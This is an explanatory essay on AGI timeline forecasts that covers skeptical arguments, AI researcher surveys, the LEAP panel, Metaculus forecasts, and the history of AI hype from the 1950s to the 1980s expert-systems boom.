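Many researchers share the doubts about current methods. According to a summary by van der Weij, the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI) surveyed 475 people, 67% from universities and 19% from companies, for a report on the future of the field. AAAI (2025) reports that 76% of respondents thought "scaling up current AI approaches" to yield AGI was "unlikely" or "very unlikely" to succeed.

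This wording covers every current approach, but The Decoder's headline, *Most AI researchers are skeptical about language models achieving AGI*, mentions only language models. The answers don't give a timeline, because a researcher can think that scaling will fail and still expect someone to find a better method by 2032. People can also reasonably disagree about what counts as current. Reasoning models trained with reinforcement learning had been public for about half a year when the report came out. Two respondents who expected the same future could have given opposite answers if one regarded these models as a new approach and the other as more scaling.

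The 76% may also describe fewer than 475 people, because respondents chose which of the report's themes to answer questions on. Only 31% chose embodied AI (AI that acts through a physical body), and AAAI warned that those answers came from a self-selected group. The chapter on embodied AI is stricter than LeCun in one respect, because it argues that neither reading nor passively watching video can teach a system how to act, and that common sense comes from interaction. Yet it found no intrinsic obstacle to human-level embodied AI.

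The scaling side can reply that people have a poor record of predicting what machines can't learn. Epoch AI gives the example of Frey and Osborne, two Oxford researchers who predicted in 2013 that computers would take over a task only where programmers could plan for every contingency. Generative AI, which learns from examples, overturned that prediction. The survey is decent evidence that most researchers saw no direct path from current methods to AGI in early 2025, but weak evidence about how long a less direct path will take.

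### More obstacles than we can see

Ege Erdil doesn't claim to know what AI still lacks, and he thinks this ignorance is a reason to expect a long wait. In a March 2025 podcast from Epoch AI, he told his colleague Matthew Barnett that the idea of having "one or two things left" to solve has a bad track record, since someone could have said the same in 2010. Each time AI masters an ability, people notice another they had overlooked because nearly everyone has it. LeCun used to ask models common-sense questions about what happens to one object when someone moves another. Models got much better at answering them, and AI companies earned more money, but the economy didn't transform, so most of what was holding AI back was something else.

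Erdil attributes the oversight to Moravec's paradox, the observation that many things that are easy for people are hard for machines. Evolution spent a very long time perfecting skills such as moving about and adjusting a plan when something goes wrong, so people vary little in them and hardly notice them, but it didn't select people for skill at chess. Erdil estimates that chess programs needed a roughly 100,000-fold gain from computing power and software progress combined to go from average club player to world champion. If humans differ that much at a skill, evolution can't have optimized it, and a machine may overtake them quickly. By this reasoning, AI's successes in mathematics are weak evidence of how soon it will be able to run a small office.

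He gave some good examples in 2025. Claude, playing the video game Pokémon Red, got stuck in a cave for days, although it could have told a human player how to get out. In another test, a model had to find a password in one of 16 numbered files, paying a dollar for each file it opened. The instructions said that if a file was empty, every file with a lower number was empty too, so the password had to be in the last file. Even reasoning models opened files at random. The puzzle is short, so a longer memory wouldn't have helped.

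To turn this into a date, Erdil and his colleague Tamay Besiroglu counted past breakthroughs. In an April 2025 interview with Patel, Besiroglu listed game-playing, then language, then abstract reasoning with code and mathematics. That is about one major ability every three years, or one for every thousandfold increase in training compute. Several might remain, including acting independently, staying coherent over long projects, and understanding sight and sound as well as people do. If three remain, they would take about nine years at that pace. The estimate based on compute is longer, because three abilities would require a billionfold increase, and Besiroglu thought the world could afford only another thousand- to ten-thousandfold before AI took a sizable share of world output. That is enough for one more ability, and the others would take longer because compute would then grow more slowly.

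In *The case for multi-decade AI timelines*, Erdil (2025) reached a similar date by extrapolating revenue. He estimated that the world pays about $20 trillion a year for work that people could do remotely. If the chipmaker Nvidia's revenue kept growing at its average rate, it would reach that sum in seven or eight years. But he expected the growth rate to fall by around 30% with each doubling, partly because internet companies' revenue doubled yearly in the 1990s before its growth slowed tenfold. If the first doubling takes a year, seven doublings take 7 years at a constant growth rate and 26 years with this slowdown. Erdil's median estimate for full automation of remote work was about 20 years away, and he gave it a 30% chance within ten.

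Barnett accepted much of this and drew a more hopeful conclusion. If AI lacked only three or four abilities and gained them as fast as the earlier ones, it would have them all in 10 to 15 years, and much of its economic value might appear suddenly when it gained the last one. Patel objected that recent breakthroughs had needed little extra computation. Turning a text predictor into a competent chatbot took about 1% more, and adding reasoning also took only a small share, so perhaps getting a model to work independently on a computer would be just as easy. Besiroglu answered that reasoning looks easy only in hindsight. Developing it in 2015 would have first required years of work on chips, data and efficient models. Patel's best response was that researchers can now start from a pretrained model that already knows most of what it needs, which they couldn't do in 2015.

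Erdil and Besiroglu also said what would change their minds, and both liked the test of whether a model can play a video game it has never seen and couldn't have read a walkthrough for. Erdil said in April 2025 that AI still seemed very far from being able to play an arbitrary game from the Steam store. If his later prediction that it will beat any of them by late 2027 is right, AI will have taken about two and a half years to overcome an obstacle he singled out. That would fit his pattern of one new ability every three years quite well, and would leave one fewer obstacle to AGI.

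His own dates have moved a long way. The earliest comes from *AI Timelines*, a November 2023 discussion with Ajeya Cotra and Daniel Kokotajlo.

| When Erdil gave it | Milestone | Median |
|---|---|---|
| November 2023 | AI could do 99% of fully remote jobs | about 2063 |
| March 2025 | AI could do any job that people could do remotely | about 2055 |
| April 2025 | Full automation of remote work | about 2045 |
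| November 2026 | Full automation | 2040 |

The milestones differ slightly, but not by enough to explain a change of more than 20 years. In the same 2023 discussion, Kokotajlo's median forecast was late 2027, four years away. That is close to what he expects now, so nearly all the convergence between them has come from changes in Erdil's forecast.

Barnett had asked about this. A forecaster whose revisions always go the same way can predict the next one and should make it now. Erdil replied that he hadn't revised often enough to show a bias. He has since revised twice more, both times toward earlier dates, which makes Barnett's question harder to dismiss. A reader who finds Erdil's reasoning persuasive should probably put the median a little earlier than he does, though the revisions don't imply that Erdil should adopt Kokotajlo's date.

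The argument that there are always more obstacles than we can see would sound as reasonable on the day before AGI arrives as it did in 2010. The pattern is a good reason to doubt anyone who says that exactly one problem remains. But we can't use it to work out whether two or ten remain, and the arrival date depends on that number.

### Capable AI, slowly adopted

Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor make an argument that doesn't depend on AI lacking any particular ability. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they compare AI to electricity and the internet, which they call normal technologies even though both changed almost everything. They argue that a technology affects society only after a long series of stages, each with its own speed limit. Narayanan's slides on *AI as Normal Technology* describe four stages. First, researchers develop a method, such as the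 large language model. Companies then build it into a product, such as a code editor. Next, early users find things to do with the product, such as making simple apps for themselves. Finally, organizations, laws and habits adapt to the technology.

Electricity shows why the last stage can take so long. As Narayanan and Kapoor recount, almost 40 years passed between Edison's first central power station and a clear effect on productivity. Factory owners at first replaced the steam engine with an electric motor and changed nothing else, which saved them little. The large gains came when they gave each machine its own motor and rearranged the factory around the flow of production. That required new buildings, skills and ways of managing people, and a better motor wouldn't have sped up these changes much.

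This argument is about effects more than capability. Narayanan and Kapoor's *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025) explicitly predicts slow change even if capabilities continue to advance rapidly. Neither LEAP's definition of AGI nor HLMI requires organizations to have changed how they work, so AI could meet either definition in 2029 without contradicting the main argument of *AI as Normal Technology*. Narayanan and Kapoor also have doubts about capability, since they think AI researchers are nowhere near building AI that improves itself, but their argument about adoption doesn't depend on those doubts.

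Proponents of scaling reply that AGI, unlike an electric motor, could help plan the workplace reorganization needed to make good use of it. AI that could do any remote job could also start work much as a new employee does, with an email account and access to the files. I expect this to weaken the comparison with electricity considerably for ordinary office work, at least in firms that are free to hire whom they like. The argument is weaker where the delay comes from outside the firm. Narayanan and Kapoor point out that air traffic control still runs on mid-20th-century technology, even though the drawbacks are well known. In law, they expect both sides of a dispute to use AI to produce more arguments, with little benefit to anyone else.

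Scott Alexander, who co-wrote *AI 2027*, replied to Narayanan and Kapoor at length and treated self-improving AI as the central disagreement. They answer that the obstacles lie outside the AI system, so it can't remove them by improving its own design. In a footnote, they acknowledge that their thesis is more likely to be wrong if AI does learn to improve itself. The two sides also disagree about the limits of human ability. Narayanan and Kapoor predict that AI won't meaningfully outperform trained people, especially teams with simple tools, at forecasting events such as elections. Alexander sees no reason why evolution would have made humans nearly as good at this as anything could be. People can test that prediction, but much of the rest is hard to score, because Narayanan and Kapoor decline to describe 2035 or 2045 and say that no new breakthrough should make anyone more skeptical of their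 view. Only evidence about how AI is used can count against it, and so far the two sides disagree about how fast AI is spreading.

### What a new chatbot can tell us

Most people form their view of AI progress by talking to a chatbot, and they can mistake fluent conversation for proof that AGI is close. Almost any person who can discuss tax law for an hour can also remember what you told them yesterday and find the right button on a web page, but a chatbot that can do the first can't necessarily do the others. When Patel said in 2025 that models were "almost there", and that he often forgot he was talking to an AI, Erdil replied that they couldn't yet book a flight properly.

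The other mistake is to take a modest new version as proof that progress has stopped. OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025 after much hype, and many users were disappointed. Narayanan and Kapoor noticed a surge of interest in their essay and called it strange. They asked how reliable people's evidence about where AI was heading could have been if one product update could change their minds. They also thought people had misread the release, because OpenAI had mainly aimed to make ChatGPT easier to use. Fewer than 1% of users had been choosing its "thinking" models on any given day, and GPT-5 switched to them automatically for questions it classified as needing them. On that reading the product was a success, but it was weak evidence of what the next model could do.

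The plateau didn't come, and METR's time horizons kept growing quickly after GPT-5. In the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Kokotajlo moved his median for the automated coder from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Eli Lifland moved his by a similar amount. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* raised the estimated chance of fully automated AI research by the end of 2028 from about 15% to a little under 30%. It also predicted that by the end of 2026 AI would have a time horizon of years or even decades on software tasks that are easy to check and need few new ideas. METR's November figure of 27 hours is far short of that. Its tasks aren't quite the same kind, but the gap suggests that people can overreact to impressive models as well as to disappointing ones.

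How much one release should change a forecast depends on how much more likely the release was under one view than under the other. Suppose someone gives AGI by 2030 even odds, and thinks a dull flagship model had a 40% chance of appearing at some point if AGI is coming by then and a 50% chance if it isn't. After seeing one, they should lower their estimate from 50% to 44%. Dropping to 20% would treat the disappointment as far stronger evidence than it is.

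Test scores, especially low ones, can mislead in the same way. A rise from 2% to 4% on a hard test represents nearly as much progress as a rise from 10% to 20%, although the second looks five times bigger and a model scoring 4% still fails almost everything. The first rise roughly doubles the model's odds of success, from one success for every 49 failures to one for every 24. The second slightly more than doubles them, from one for every nine to one for every four. On METR's curve, with tasks of equal length and a typical β, the first rise requires a time horizon 2.3 times longer and the second requires one 2.6 times longer. Five more rises like the first would take the score from 4% to about 60%, and most people would notice only the last few.

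On a test of 100 questions, a rise from 2% to 4% is only two more right answers, which could easily be luck. The curve also holds only if the model needs just more of what it already has. If half the questions require an ability it lacks, the score will climb the same way at first and then stop near 50%. MIT FutureTech's *New MIT research overturns prior view* (2026) disputes the idea, encouraged by METR's results, that models typically go from almost never succeeding at a task to almost always succeeding within a few years. A low score that has just doubled is therefore a reason to test the next model on the same questions and see which ones it still gets wrong.

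## What surveys, expert panels and forecasting crowds predict

Readers who can't choose between the two views on the arguments alone can look at what large groups of informed people expect. The groups' median dates for AGI or something like it range from 2030 to 2116. The spread comes partly from differences in what people believe and partly from how the organizers chose participants, worded the question and combined the answers.

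### Surveys of AI researchers

The best-known surveys come from the research group AI Impacts, where Katja Grace has led them since 2016. According to AI Impacts' *FAQ*, the team wrote to about 20,000 researchers for the 2023 round, everyone it could reach who had recently published at one of six leading conferences and journals. It received 2,778 replies, a response rate of 15%. The team paid participants, and its invitation described the topic only as "the future of AI progress" to avoid attracting mainly people with strong views about risk. Most questions went to a random share of respondents, and 1,714 people gave forecasts for HLMI and 774 for full automation of labor.

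The 15% response rate of Grace's *Survey of 2,778 AI authors* (2024) leaves plenty of room for bias. One commenter suspected that researchers who don't worry about AI had never opened the survey. AI Impacts answers that respondents who had hardly thought about smarter-than-human machines gave the same median risk of human extinction as everyone else. This addresses the concern well for the risk estimates, but not for the dates. Researchers who did their undergraduate study in Asia were only 84% as likely as average to respond, and they expected HLMI 11 years earlier than the others, so a more representative sample would probably have given a slightly earlier date.

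Grace and colleagues fitted a gamma distribution to each respondent's three points. This distribution has two parameters, so it can match two of the points but usually not all three. In *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, Adamczewski (2024) found some poor fits. One respondent gave a milestone a 90% chance within 150 years, but the fitted curve put the chance at 99.98%. However, the pooled result hardly changed when he used curves that pass through all three points.

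The way of pooling matters more. Grace and colleagues averaged everyone's probabilities for each year:

P(t) = [F₁(t) + F₂(t) + … + Fₙ(t)] / n

F₁(t) is the first person's probability that the milestone will be feasible by year t, n is the number of people, and P(t) is the pooled probability. Averaging the years instead would not have worked, because a few people gave enormous numbers. Among people who gave the number of years until HLMI had a 50% chance, the median answer was 20 and the mean was 1,310.

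Averaging probabilities can also mislead. If five people give a milestone chances of 1%, 2%, 5%, 60% and 90%, the average is 32%, which is far from every answer. The median is 5%, which is close to what most of them think but doesn't reflect how confident the other two are. Adamczewski found a similar split over full automation of labor by 2100, with one large cluster of answers near zero and another near certainty. The averaged curve reaches 80% only in 2843 because the cluster near zero keeps the average low.

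Adamczewski pooled by the median instead. He also merged the answers about HLMI with those about full automation, since both questions ask roughly when machines could do all human work. His combined estimate is a 20% chance by 2048, 50% by 2073 and 80% by 2103. He has very little confidence that the median is better than the mean here, and merging may bring in whatever confusion produced the 2116 date, so 2073 isn't obviously closer than 2047 to what researchers think. The 26-year gap comes entirely from which answers were used and how they were combined, which is a good reason not to quote either year alone.

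He would rather people reported the spread. The middle half of respondents put the chance of full automation by 2048 at anywhere from 1% to 60%. Many researchers seem unaware of how widely their forecasts differ. When Grace and colleagues asked respondents how much they disagreed with the typical AI researcher about the timing of HLMI, only 10% answered "a lot".

### How the wording moves the date

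Half of the respondents gave years for fixed probabilities, and half gave probabilities for fixed years (10, 20 and 40 years ahead in the case of HLMI). The first group gave HLMI even odds of arriving by 2040, 17 years away, and the second by 2057, 34 years away, although a perfectly consistent person would describe the same curve either way. The published date of 2047 gives both versions equal weight.

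Asking about fixed years had also produced later dates in previous surveys, and Grace and colleagues don't know which version of the question is more accurate. Respondents may take the years in the question as a hint, so mentioning 40 years could make a wait that long seem normal. The gap of almost 70 years between HLMI and full automation is also a framing effect, insofar as both questions describe the same event. In *AI Impacts Survey*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz described the survey as very large and "full of contradictions".

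The changes between rounds are more trustworthy than the dates, because AI Impacts has kept its questions almost identical. The HLMI median was 2061 in the 2016 survey and 2060 in 2022, then moved 13 years closer, to 2047, in 2023. Full automation moved from 2164 to 2116 between the 2022 and 2023 rounds. ChatGPT and GPT-4 came out between those two rounds. Framing can't explain the shift, since even respondents given the fixed-years version in 2023 put HLMI 34 years away, compared with 37 years in the combined estimate from 2022.

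Müller and Bostrom (2016), in *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence*, reported an older poll that gave even odds of HLMI around 2040 to 2050. They defined HLMI as a machine that could do most human professions at least as well as a typical person, which is much easier than doing every task better and more cheaply. Researchers in 2023 gave a similar date for the harder target, so they expected more from AI by then than the earlier respondents did.

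Those answers are three years old and predate the first reasoning models. AI Impacts surveyed researchers again in 2024, so the 2047 date does not come from its latest survey.

### The LEAP panel

*The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) describes a different design, in which the Forecasting Research Institute surveys the same panel every month. The panel includes computer scientists, economists, policy researchers, people from industry and superforecasters, and the institute also surveys the general public. For dates, it reports each group's median answer, so a single extreme answer, such as a million years, does not distort the result.

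In April and May 2026, the panel's superforecasters gave a median year of 2047 for AGI, and its experts gave 2050. Both dates assume that AGI arrives before 2100, and both groups gave that an 80% chance.

These are forecasts of when most of the panel will agree that AGI exists, which may be some time after it arrives. A panelist who expects AGI in 2035, followed by five years of argument over whether it counts, should answer 2040. The definition adds a little more uncertainty, because the main text of the institute's summary sets the bar at the 90th-percentile professional, while a footnote refers to the top human performance on the vast majority of non-physical work tasks.

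Asking panelists to predict the panel's later verdict had already caused a dispute over the first round, in 2025. Panelists read descriptions of slow, moderate and rapid AI progress by the end of 2030, and predicted what share of the panel would eventually choose each as the best match. The average expert predicted 23% for the rapid scenario. The institute at first presented this as a 23% chance of rapid progress.

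Critics, including the blogger titotal, objected that a vote share is not a probability. A pollster who expects a candidate to get 55% of the vote may be almost certain that the candidate will win. The question also didn't make clear whether panelists should give the expected vote share or the most likely one. If a panelist sees a 51% chance that everyone will vote for the rapid scenario and a 49% chance that nobody will, the expected share is 51% but the most likely share is 100%. One of the report's authors defended the method because it lets the institute reward accurate answers to a question that is otherwise a matter of opinion. But the institute accepted the point about wording. By December 2025 it had changed its report and its announcement, *Introducing LEAP* (2025), to describe the 23% as the share of panelists whom the average expert expects to choose the rapid scenario.

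The 2050 date avoids this problem because the 2026 question asked directly for the probability that a majority would agree. Its weakness is that the experts' nearer forecasts imply a sharp slowdown. The median expert expected METR's longest time horizon at 80% success to be 3.4 hours at the end of 2026, and gave even odds that it would reach 8 hours by 2030. That implies a doubling roughly every two and a half to three years. METR's long-run trend is a doubling every seven months, which would bring 8 hours around September 2027. The two medians may come from different experts. Still, a reader who sees no reason for such a slowdown should probably expect AGI before 2050. Superforecasters expected the 8-hour mark by 2028, much closer to the trend.

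The panel also expects AI to matter a great deal before people agree to call it AGI. The Forecasting Research Institute asked how AI's impact by 2040 would compare with that of earlier technologies. On average, experts gave a 24% chance that it would be comparable to the impact of agriculture and an 11% chance that it would be comparable to the rise of humans, or 35% for one or the other. Multiplying the median expert's 80% by the 25% chance of a verdict by 2039 gives only a 20% chance of agreed AGI by then.

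### Metaculus

Metaculus lets anyone enter a probability distribution over dates and revise it at any time. The site combines these forecasts, giving more weight to recent ones. Its AGI question, whose four tests include assembling a model car, has drawn nearly 2,000 forecasts, according to 80,000 Hours. In 2020, the median forecast put AGI about 50 years away. By early 2025 the median had fallen to about 2031, and in February 2026 it was 2033, with a 25% chance of AGI by 2029.

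Two other groups have forecast the same four-part milestone, so their forecasts can be compared directly. In 2022, a panel of 33 superforecasters gave it a 25% chance by about 2048. A year later Samotsvety, a team of superforecasters who follow AI much more closely, gave it about 28% by 2030. Some of the gap is due to ChatGPT, which was released between the two forecasts, and Samotsvety's own dates had also moved considerably earlier since 2022. But ChatGPT probably doesn't explain all of it. People who choose to spend their time forecasting AI tend to expect more from it, and 80,000 Hours thinks the same is true of Metaculus users.

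### How named forecasters have changed their minds

A crowd's median forecast can change because different people take part. FutureSearch's *How long until AI automates all cognitive labor?* (2026) avoids this by tracking individuals who have published at least two precise forecasts. It also tracks Metaculus and FutureSearch's own forecast. It uses one milestone for all of them, when machines can do most purely cognitive labor better, faster and more cheaply than people, but acknowledges that this definition fits some of the forecasters only loosely.

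From 2023 to early 2025, most of these forecasters moved their dates earlier, with Besiroglu among the exceptions. During 2025, Kokotajlo, Lifland, the forecaster Peter Wildeford, Anthropic's chief executive Dario Amodei and the Metaculus crowd all moved their dates later, and only Benjamin Todd moved his earlier. Between January and April 2026, everyone who revised a forecast moved it earlier. By August, Lifland and Kokotajlo had moved their dates slightly earlier again.

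FutureSearch makes the same point Barnett made to Erdil, that good forecasters shouldn't be able to predict their own next revision, but partly concedes that it has a fair idea what its next revision will be. The exact rule is a little looser, requiring only that today's probability equal the average of the probabilities the forecaster might hold later, weighted by how likely each one is. For example, someone might give AGI by 2030 a 40% chance. They might also expect an 80% chance of dull news that would lower this to 35% and a 20% chance of spectacular news that would raise it to 60%. The average is 0.8 × 35% + 0.2 × 60% = 40%, so the forecast is sound even though this person will probably lower it.

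Median dates also drift later even when forecasters don't change their minds. Someone who always gives AGI a 10% chance of arriving in the next year has a median about six and a half years away, and each year without AGI moves that median a year later. This effect could explain up to half of Metaculus's two-year delay between early 2025 and early 2026. Time alone can't move a median earlier, so the revisions to earlier dates in early 2026 must have come from new evidence or the correction of old mistakes.

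That makes the 2026 revisions more informative than those of 2025, but less so than you would expect from how many there are. FutureSearch links each swing to the companies setting the pace at the time: first OpenAI with ChatGPT, then xAI, Meta and Google, then Anthropic, which made rapid progress in early 2026. Forecasters who all react to the same few releases don't provide a dozen independent opinions. When their forecasts move later one year and earlier the next, at least some of the movement is probably overreaction, and the average over a year or more may be a better guide than the latest forecasts.

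Over a longer period, forecast dates have mostly moved earlier. 80,000 Hours found that every group it reviewed had shortened its estimates in recent years, and Metaculus users brought their median forward by almost four decades between 2020 and 2026. This suggests that forecasters began with dates that were much too late, or at least were slow to respond to evidence. It doesn't establish that today's dates are also too late. Metaculus forecasts moved later for a year from January 2025, despite the earlier trend.

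### Why the groups disagree

The table also includes people who entered the AI Futures Project's survey of forecasts for 2025. Their median forecast for HLMI was 2030, according to the project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026*, but the survey defined HLMI to cover only cognitive tasks.

| Group | Forecast made | Target | Median year |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Futures Project's survey participants | for the 2025 survey | AI better than people at every cognitive task | 2030 |
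| Metaculus users | February 2026 | AGI by four tests, one of them robotic | 2033 |
| AI researchers (AI Impacts) | late 2023 | HLMI | 2047 |
| Superforecasters (LEAP) | April–May 2026 | Panel agrees that AGI exists | 2047, if before 2100 |
| Experts (LEAP) | April–May 2026 | Panel agrees that AGI exists | 2050, if before 2100 |
| AI researchers (AI Impacts) | late 2023 | Full automation of labor | 2116 |

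Definitions explain less of this than one might expect. LEAP's AGI leaves out manual work, so it should arrive before HLMI, and LEAP's experts answered after two and a half more years of rapid progress. Yet their date is three years later than the researchers' date for HLMI. The wait for the panel's agreement may account for a few of the years, and the different methods of pooling forecasts for some more. The rest probably comes from who was asked, since LEAP includes economists and policy researchers, who may give more weight to obstacles outside the laboratory.

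At the other extreme, the AI Futures Project's participants chose to fill in a detailed questionnaire from the organization that published *AI 2027*, which people who think AGI is generations away have less reason to do. AI Impacts works harder than any of the others to reach researchers with no special interest in the question. But expertise in, say, image recognition doesn't make someone good at forecasting a whole field, and only about 10% of its respondents said they had thought a great deal about the social impacts of smarter-than-human machines. Survey organizers can rarely find people who follow AGI closely but had no prior interest in it.

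The groups have different incentives. In January 2025, leaders of AI companies were predicting AGI in two to five years, and they had reason to impress investors and potential recruits. They had also seen unreleased models, and Todd judges that their recent short-term predictions were only slightly too optimistic, while superforecasters and the public underestimated progress the most. Anonymous survey respondents have no commercial stake in their answers, but they also have little reason to spend an hour making three probabilities consistent. Metaculus users build a reputation on questions that resolve, though the AGI question may not affect it for years.

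The groups also revise at different speeds. Between mid-2025 and spring 2026, LEAP twice asked the same 264 experts and superforecasters to rate AI's likely impact by 2040 on a ten-point scale, on which electricity is an 8 and agriculture a 9. The superforecasters' average rose from 7.50 to 7.89 and the experts' from 7.86 to 8.06, and 74% of the participants stayed within one point of their earlier answer. Metaculus users can respond to a new model the same afternoon, so they notice real progress sooner but also overreact sooner. The researchers in the AI Impacts survey answered once, in the autumn of 2023, when the longest time horizon was well under an hour.

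## Do past waves of AI hype discredit today's forecasts?

The AI wave of the 1960s included confident forecasts of human-level AI, but the wave of the 1980s was mostly about selling narrow software. People who distrust all of these dates often say that AI researchers promised human-level machines in both decades, and that both times the promises failed and the funding collapsed. That account is about half right, and some of the most famous quotations read differently in the original.

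### The first wave, 1956 to 1974

AI began as a field with a workshop at Dartmouth College in 1956. A year later Herbert Simon, one of its founders, gave a talk he had written with his colleague Allen Newell. The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus quotes the talk's four predictions in *Alchemy and Artificial Intelligence* (1965). Simon and Newell predicted that within ten years computers would win the world chess championship, prove an important new theorem, and write music that critics admired, and that most theories in psychology would take the form of computer programs or statements about such programs. The chess and theorem predictions had clearly failed by 1967, but both came true about 40 years after the talk. In 1996 a program proved the Robbins conjecture, an algebra problem that had been open since the 1930s, and in 1997 a computer beat the world chess champion.

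Simon's best-known forecast is that machines would be capable, "within twenty years, of doing any work that a man can do". Writers often date it to 1965, when he reprinted it in a book. Luke Muehlhauser (2016), who studied past AI forecasts for Open Philanthropy, traces it to a 1960 essay. There, Simon expected people to keep the jobs in which machines had the smallest advantage, such as operating earth-moving equipment or serving customers face to face. Muehlhauser therefore doubts that Simon meant anything like HLMI. In *Cognitive Comparative Advantage and the Organization of Work* (2002), the economist Richard Langlois thinks the essay's predictions have held up remarkably well. This context softens Simon's forecast about jobs, but his forecast that machines would be technologically capable of all human work by 1980 was still wrong.

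The boldest quotation is also the least reliable. In 1970 *Life* magazine quoted Marvin Minsky of MIT as expecting a machine with the general intelligence of an average person in three to eight years. Minsky denied saying it and wrote a long rebuttal. As Muehlhauser points out, the same article called Alan Turing "Ronald" and described a robot that could explore the Moon for months, when the real one could barely get down a straight corridor. Minsky did write in 1967 that he was convinced the problem of creating artificial intelligence would be "substantially solved" within a generation. The mathematician I. J. Good guessed in 1962 that machines would surpass people around 1978. By 1970 he had moved his guess 16 years later, to 1994, give or take ten years.

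Many of their colleagues expected a longer wait. Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, wrote in 1963 that machines smarter than people were a long way off, if they ever came. In a 1972 survey of 67 British and American computer scientists, 27% expected human-level AI within 20 years, 32% in 20 to 50 years and 42% later. More than half turned out to be too optimistic, but most had not expected it within 20 years.

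The optimists did have working programs as evidence. One by Newell, Simon and their colleague J. C. Shaw had proved 38 of 52 theorems from a classic work of logic. Some researchers also believed that whoever understood great chess would understand intelligence in general. Dreyfus found that the work that followed showed a pattern of "early, dramatic success followed by sudden unexpected difficulties". After nine years, chess programs still played badly, and the only improvement he could see was that they now used a full board instead of a six-by-six one. Five government agencies had spent about $16 million on machine translation without getting a good translator. He quotes the linguist Yehoshua Bar-Hillel's explanation that researchers had quickly solved many problems and hadn't noticed that these were the easy ones.

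Dreyfus also tried to explain why progress stopped. Someone betting on a horse usually considers its age, jockey and past results, but will also notice if the jockey has just had a fight with the owner. Dreyfus argued that a program must either check every fact like this and never finish, or leave most out and sometimes miss the one that matters. He concluded that digital computers could handle logic but not natural language or varied, distorted patterns. He thought those would require a different kind of machine. Muehlhauser finds this critique of 1960s methods largely correct, and notes that Dreyfus often wrote "digital computer" when he meant one programmed in the style of the time. Taken literally, the conclusion was wrong, since language models run on digital computers.

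Dreyfus has been misquoted too. *MacHack Attack*, a history on Chess.com, says he claimed that no program could beat a ten-year-old at chess. In 1965 he actually wrote that a ten-year-old novice had beaten one program in 1960, and that no program yet played even amateur chess. He was describing the record so far, although he did expect little further progress. His description was soon out of date, and he lost to a computer himself in 1967 (*The chess game “Hubert Dreyfus vs. Mac Hack Ⅵ” (1967) annotated*, 2017).

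In Britain, the main funder of university science asked James Lighthill, a Cambridge applied mathematician, for an outsider's view of AI. The *Lighthill Report* (1973) blamed many of the field's disappointments on the "combinatorial explosion", the rapid growth in the number of possibilities a program must consider as a problem gets bigger. In chess, for example, a player has about 30 legal moves in a typical position, so looking ahead by one more move from each side means examining about 900 times as many positions. Even a much faster computer can search only slightly further ahead. Programs worked well only when people had built in a lot of knowledge about the particular problem.

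Lighthill also made the argument from hype. Scientists had told him in letters that an all-purpose intelligence was possible in the 1980s, and one exceeding human intelligence by 2000. He replied that it might be wise to compare "the predictions of the past against performance". He was right to doubt those dates, and British academics and funders lost confidence in AI for almost a decade.

### The 1980s boom

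The next boom was in expert systems, programs that store a specialist's knowledge as if-then rules and apply them to each case. One configured customers' orders at the computer maker Digital Equipment, and by 1986 it was saving the company an estimated $40 million a year. Ted Senator (2026), in *Implications for AI Research*, puts commercial investment in expert systems at about $1 billion in 1985.

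Governments also joined in the hype. The *Los Angeles Times* (1989) described Japan's Fifth Generation project, launched in 1982, as a multibillion-dollar effort to produce a machine that could think, talk and obey voice commands. It ended up costing ¥54.15 billion, or about $417 million, according to figures in Akira Ishikawa's *A Retrospective and Prospects of the Fifth Generation Computer Project* (1993). In June 1992, the project was ending without having met many of its goals, and the Japanese government was offering the project's software free to anyone who wanted it, according to a *New York Times* story reproduced in Thayer Watkins's *The Fifth Generation Project in Japan*.

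Senator explains why expert systems disappointed their buyers. Collecting and updating the rules was expensive, the systems couldn't learn, and they became unreliable when a case fell even slightly outside what their rules covered. They also often handled only a small part of a job. Diagnosis, for example, takes up little of a doctor's day, so even a good diagnostic program saved little time. Cheaper general-purpose computers also overtook the special machines that companies had bought to run AI software. *AI winter*, an archived history, dates the collapse of the market for those machines to 1987 and the end of new AI spending by the US military's Strategic Computing Initiative to 1988.

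Researchers foresaw the danger and discussed it at a 1984 conference (McDermott, Waldrop and colleagues, 1985, *The Dark Ages of AI*). Drew McDermott described a worst case in which, within five years, the military program would collapse, the Fifth Generation would achieve nothing, every startup would fail and nobody could get funding for AI. He thought even a milder version unlikely, but much of the worst case happened.

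Hardly anyone in this boom was forecasting AGI. The collection of published forecasts that Muehlhauser used contained only three individual predictions of human-level AI made between 1971 and 1992, two by the roboticist Hans Moravec and one by the AI scientist David Waltz. The collection had gaps, so the true number was probably higher. All three forecasts compared trends in computing power with the brain, much as Cotra did later, and had little to do with expert systems. The 1980s are good evidence that companies can buy too much of an immature technology, but they provide very little evidence about forecasts of AGI.

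Muehlhauser found one period of over-optimism about human-level AI, from 1956 to 1973, which people often exaggerate. After that, most researchers were careful not to repeat the mistake. He had often heard instead that AI suffers from repeated hype, and that we should therefore expect today's projections to be too optimistic. To check, he read or skimmed several histories of AI and traced many predictions to their original sources. He advised against drawing strong conclusions from patterns in the old forecasts, partly because so many came from the same few circles.

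He also asked whether he would have believed the hype in the first wave. He thought he might have if he had studied the question for less than 15 hours, mostly by talking to optimists like Simon and Minsky, but that after more than 40 hours he would probably have ended up closer to Shannon's view. He admits this is a guess made with hindsight, but it suggests that a careful outsider could have resisted the hype. That doesn't help us much today, because people who have spent years on the question still disagree.

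### How big a discount?

The argument from hype is that confident experts once forecast human-level AI within a few decades and were wrong, so today's confident experts deserve less trust. This is reasonable, but how much less trust they deserve depends on how often experts make such forecasts when AGI is not close.

Suppose you give AGI within ten years a 20% chance before hearing from any expert, and you think there is a 90% chance that experts would announce it if it really were that close. If there were only a 10% chance of the same announcement when AGI is further off, hearing it should raise your estimate to

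0.2 × 0.9 / (0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.1) = 69%

If the history of AI persuades you that the chance of a false alarm is 50%, the same announcement raises your estimate only from 20% to 31%. The experts have lost most of their influence because of the false alarms, but their announcement still raises your estimate. Past hype can make an expert's forecast nearly worthless as evidence, but it can't turn the forecast into evidence that AGI is far away unless experts are more likely to predict AGI when it is far away than when it is near.

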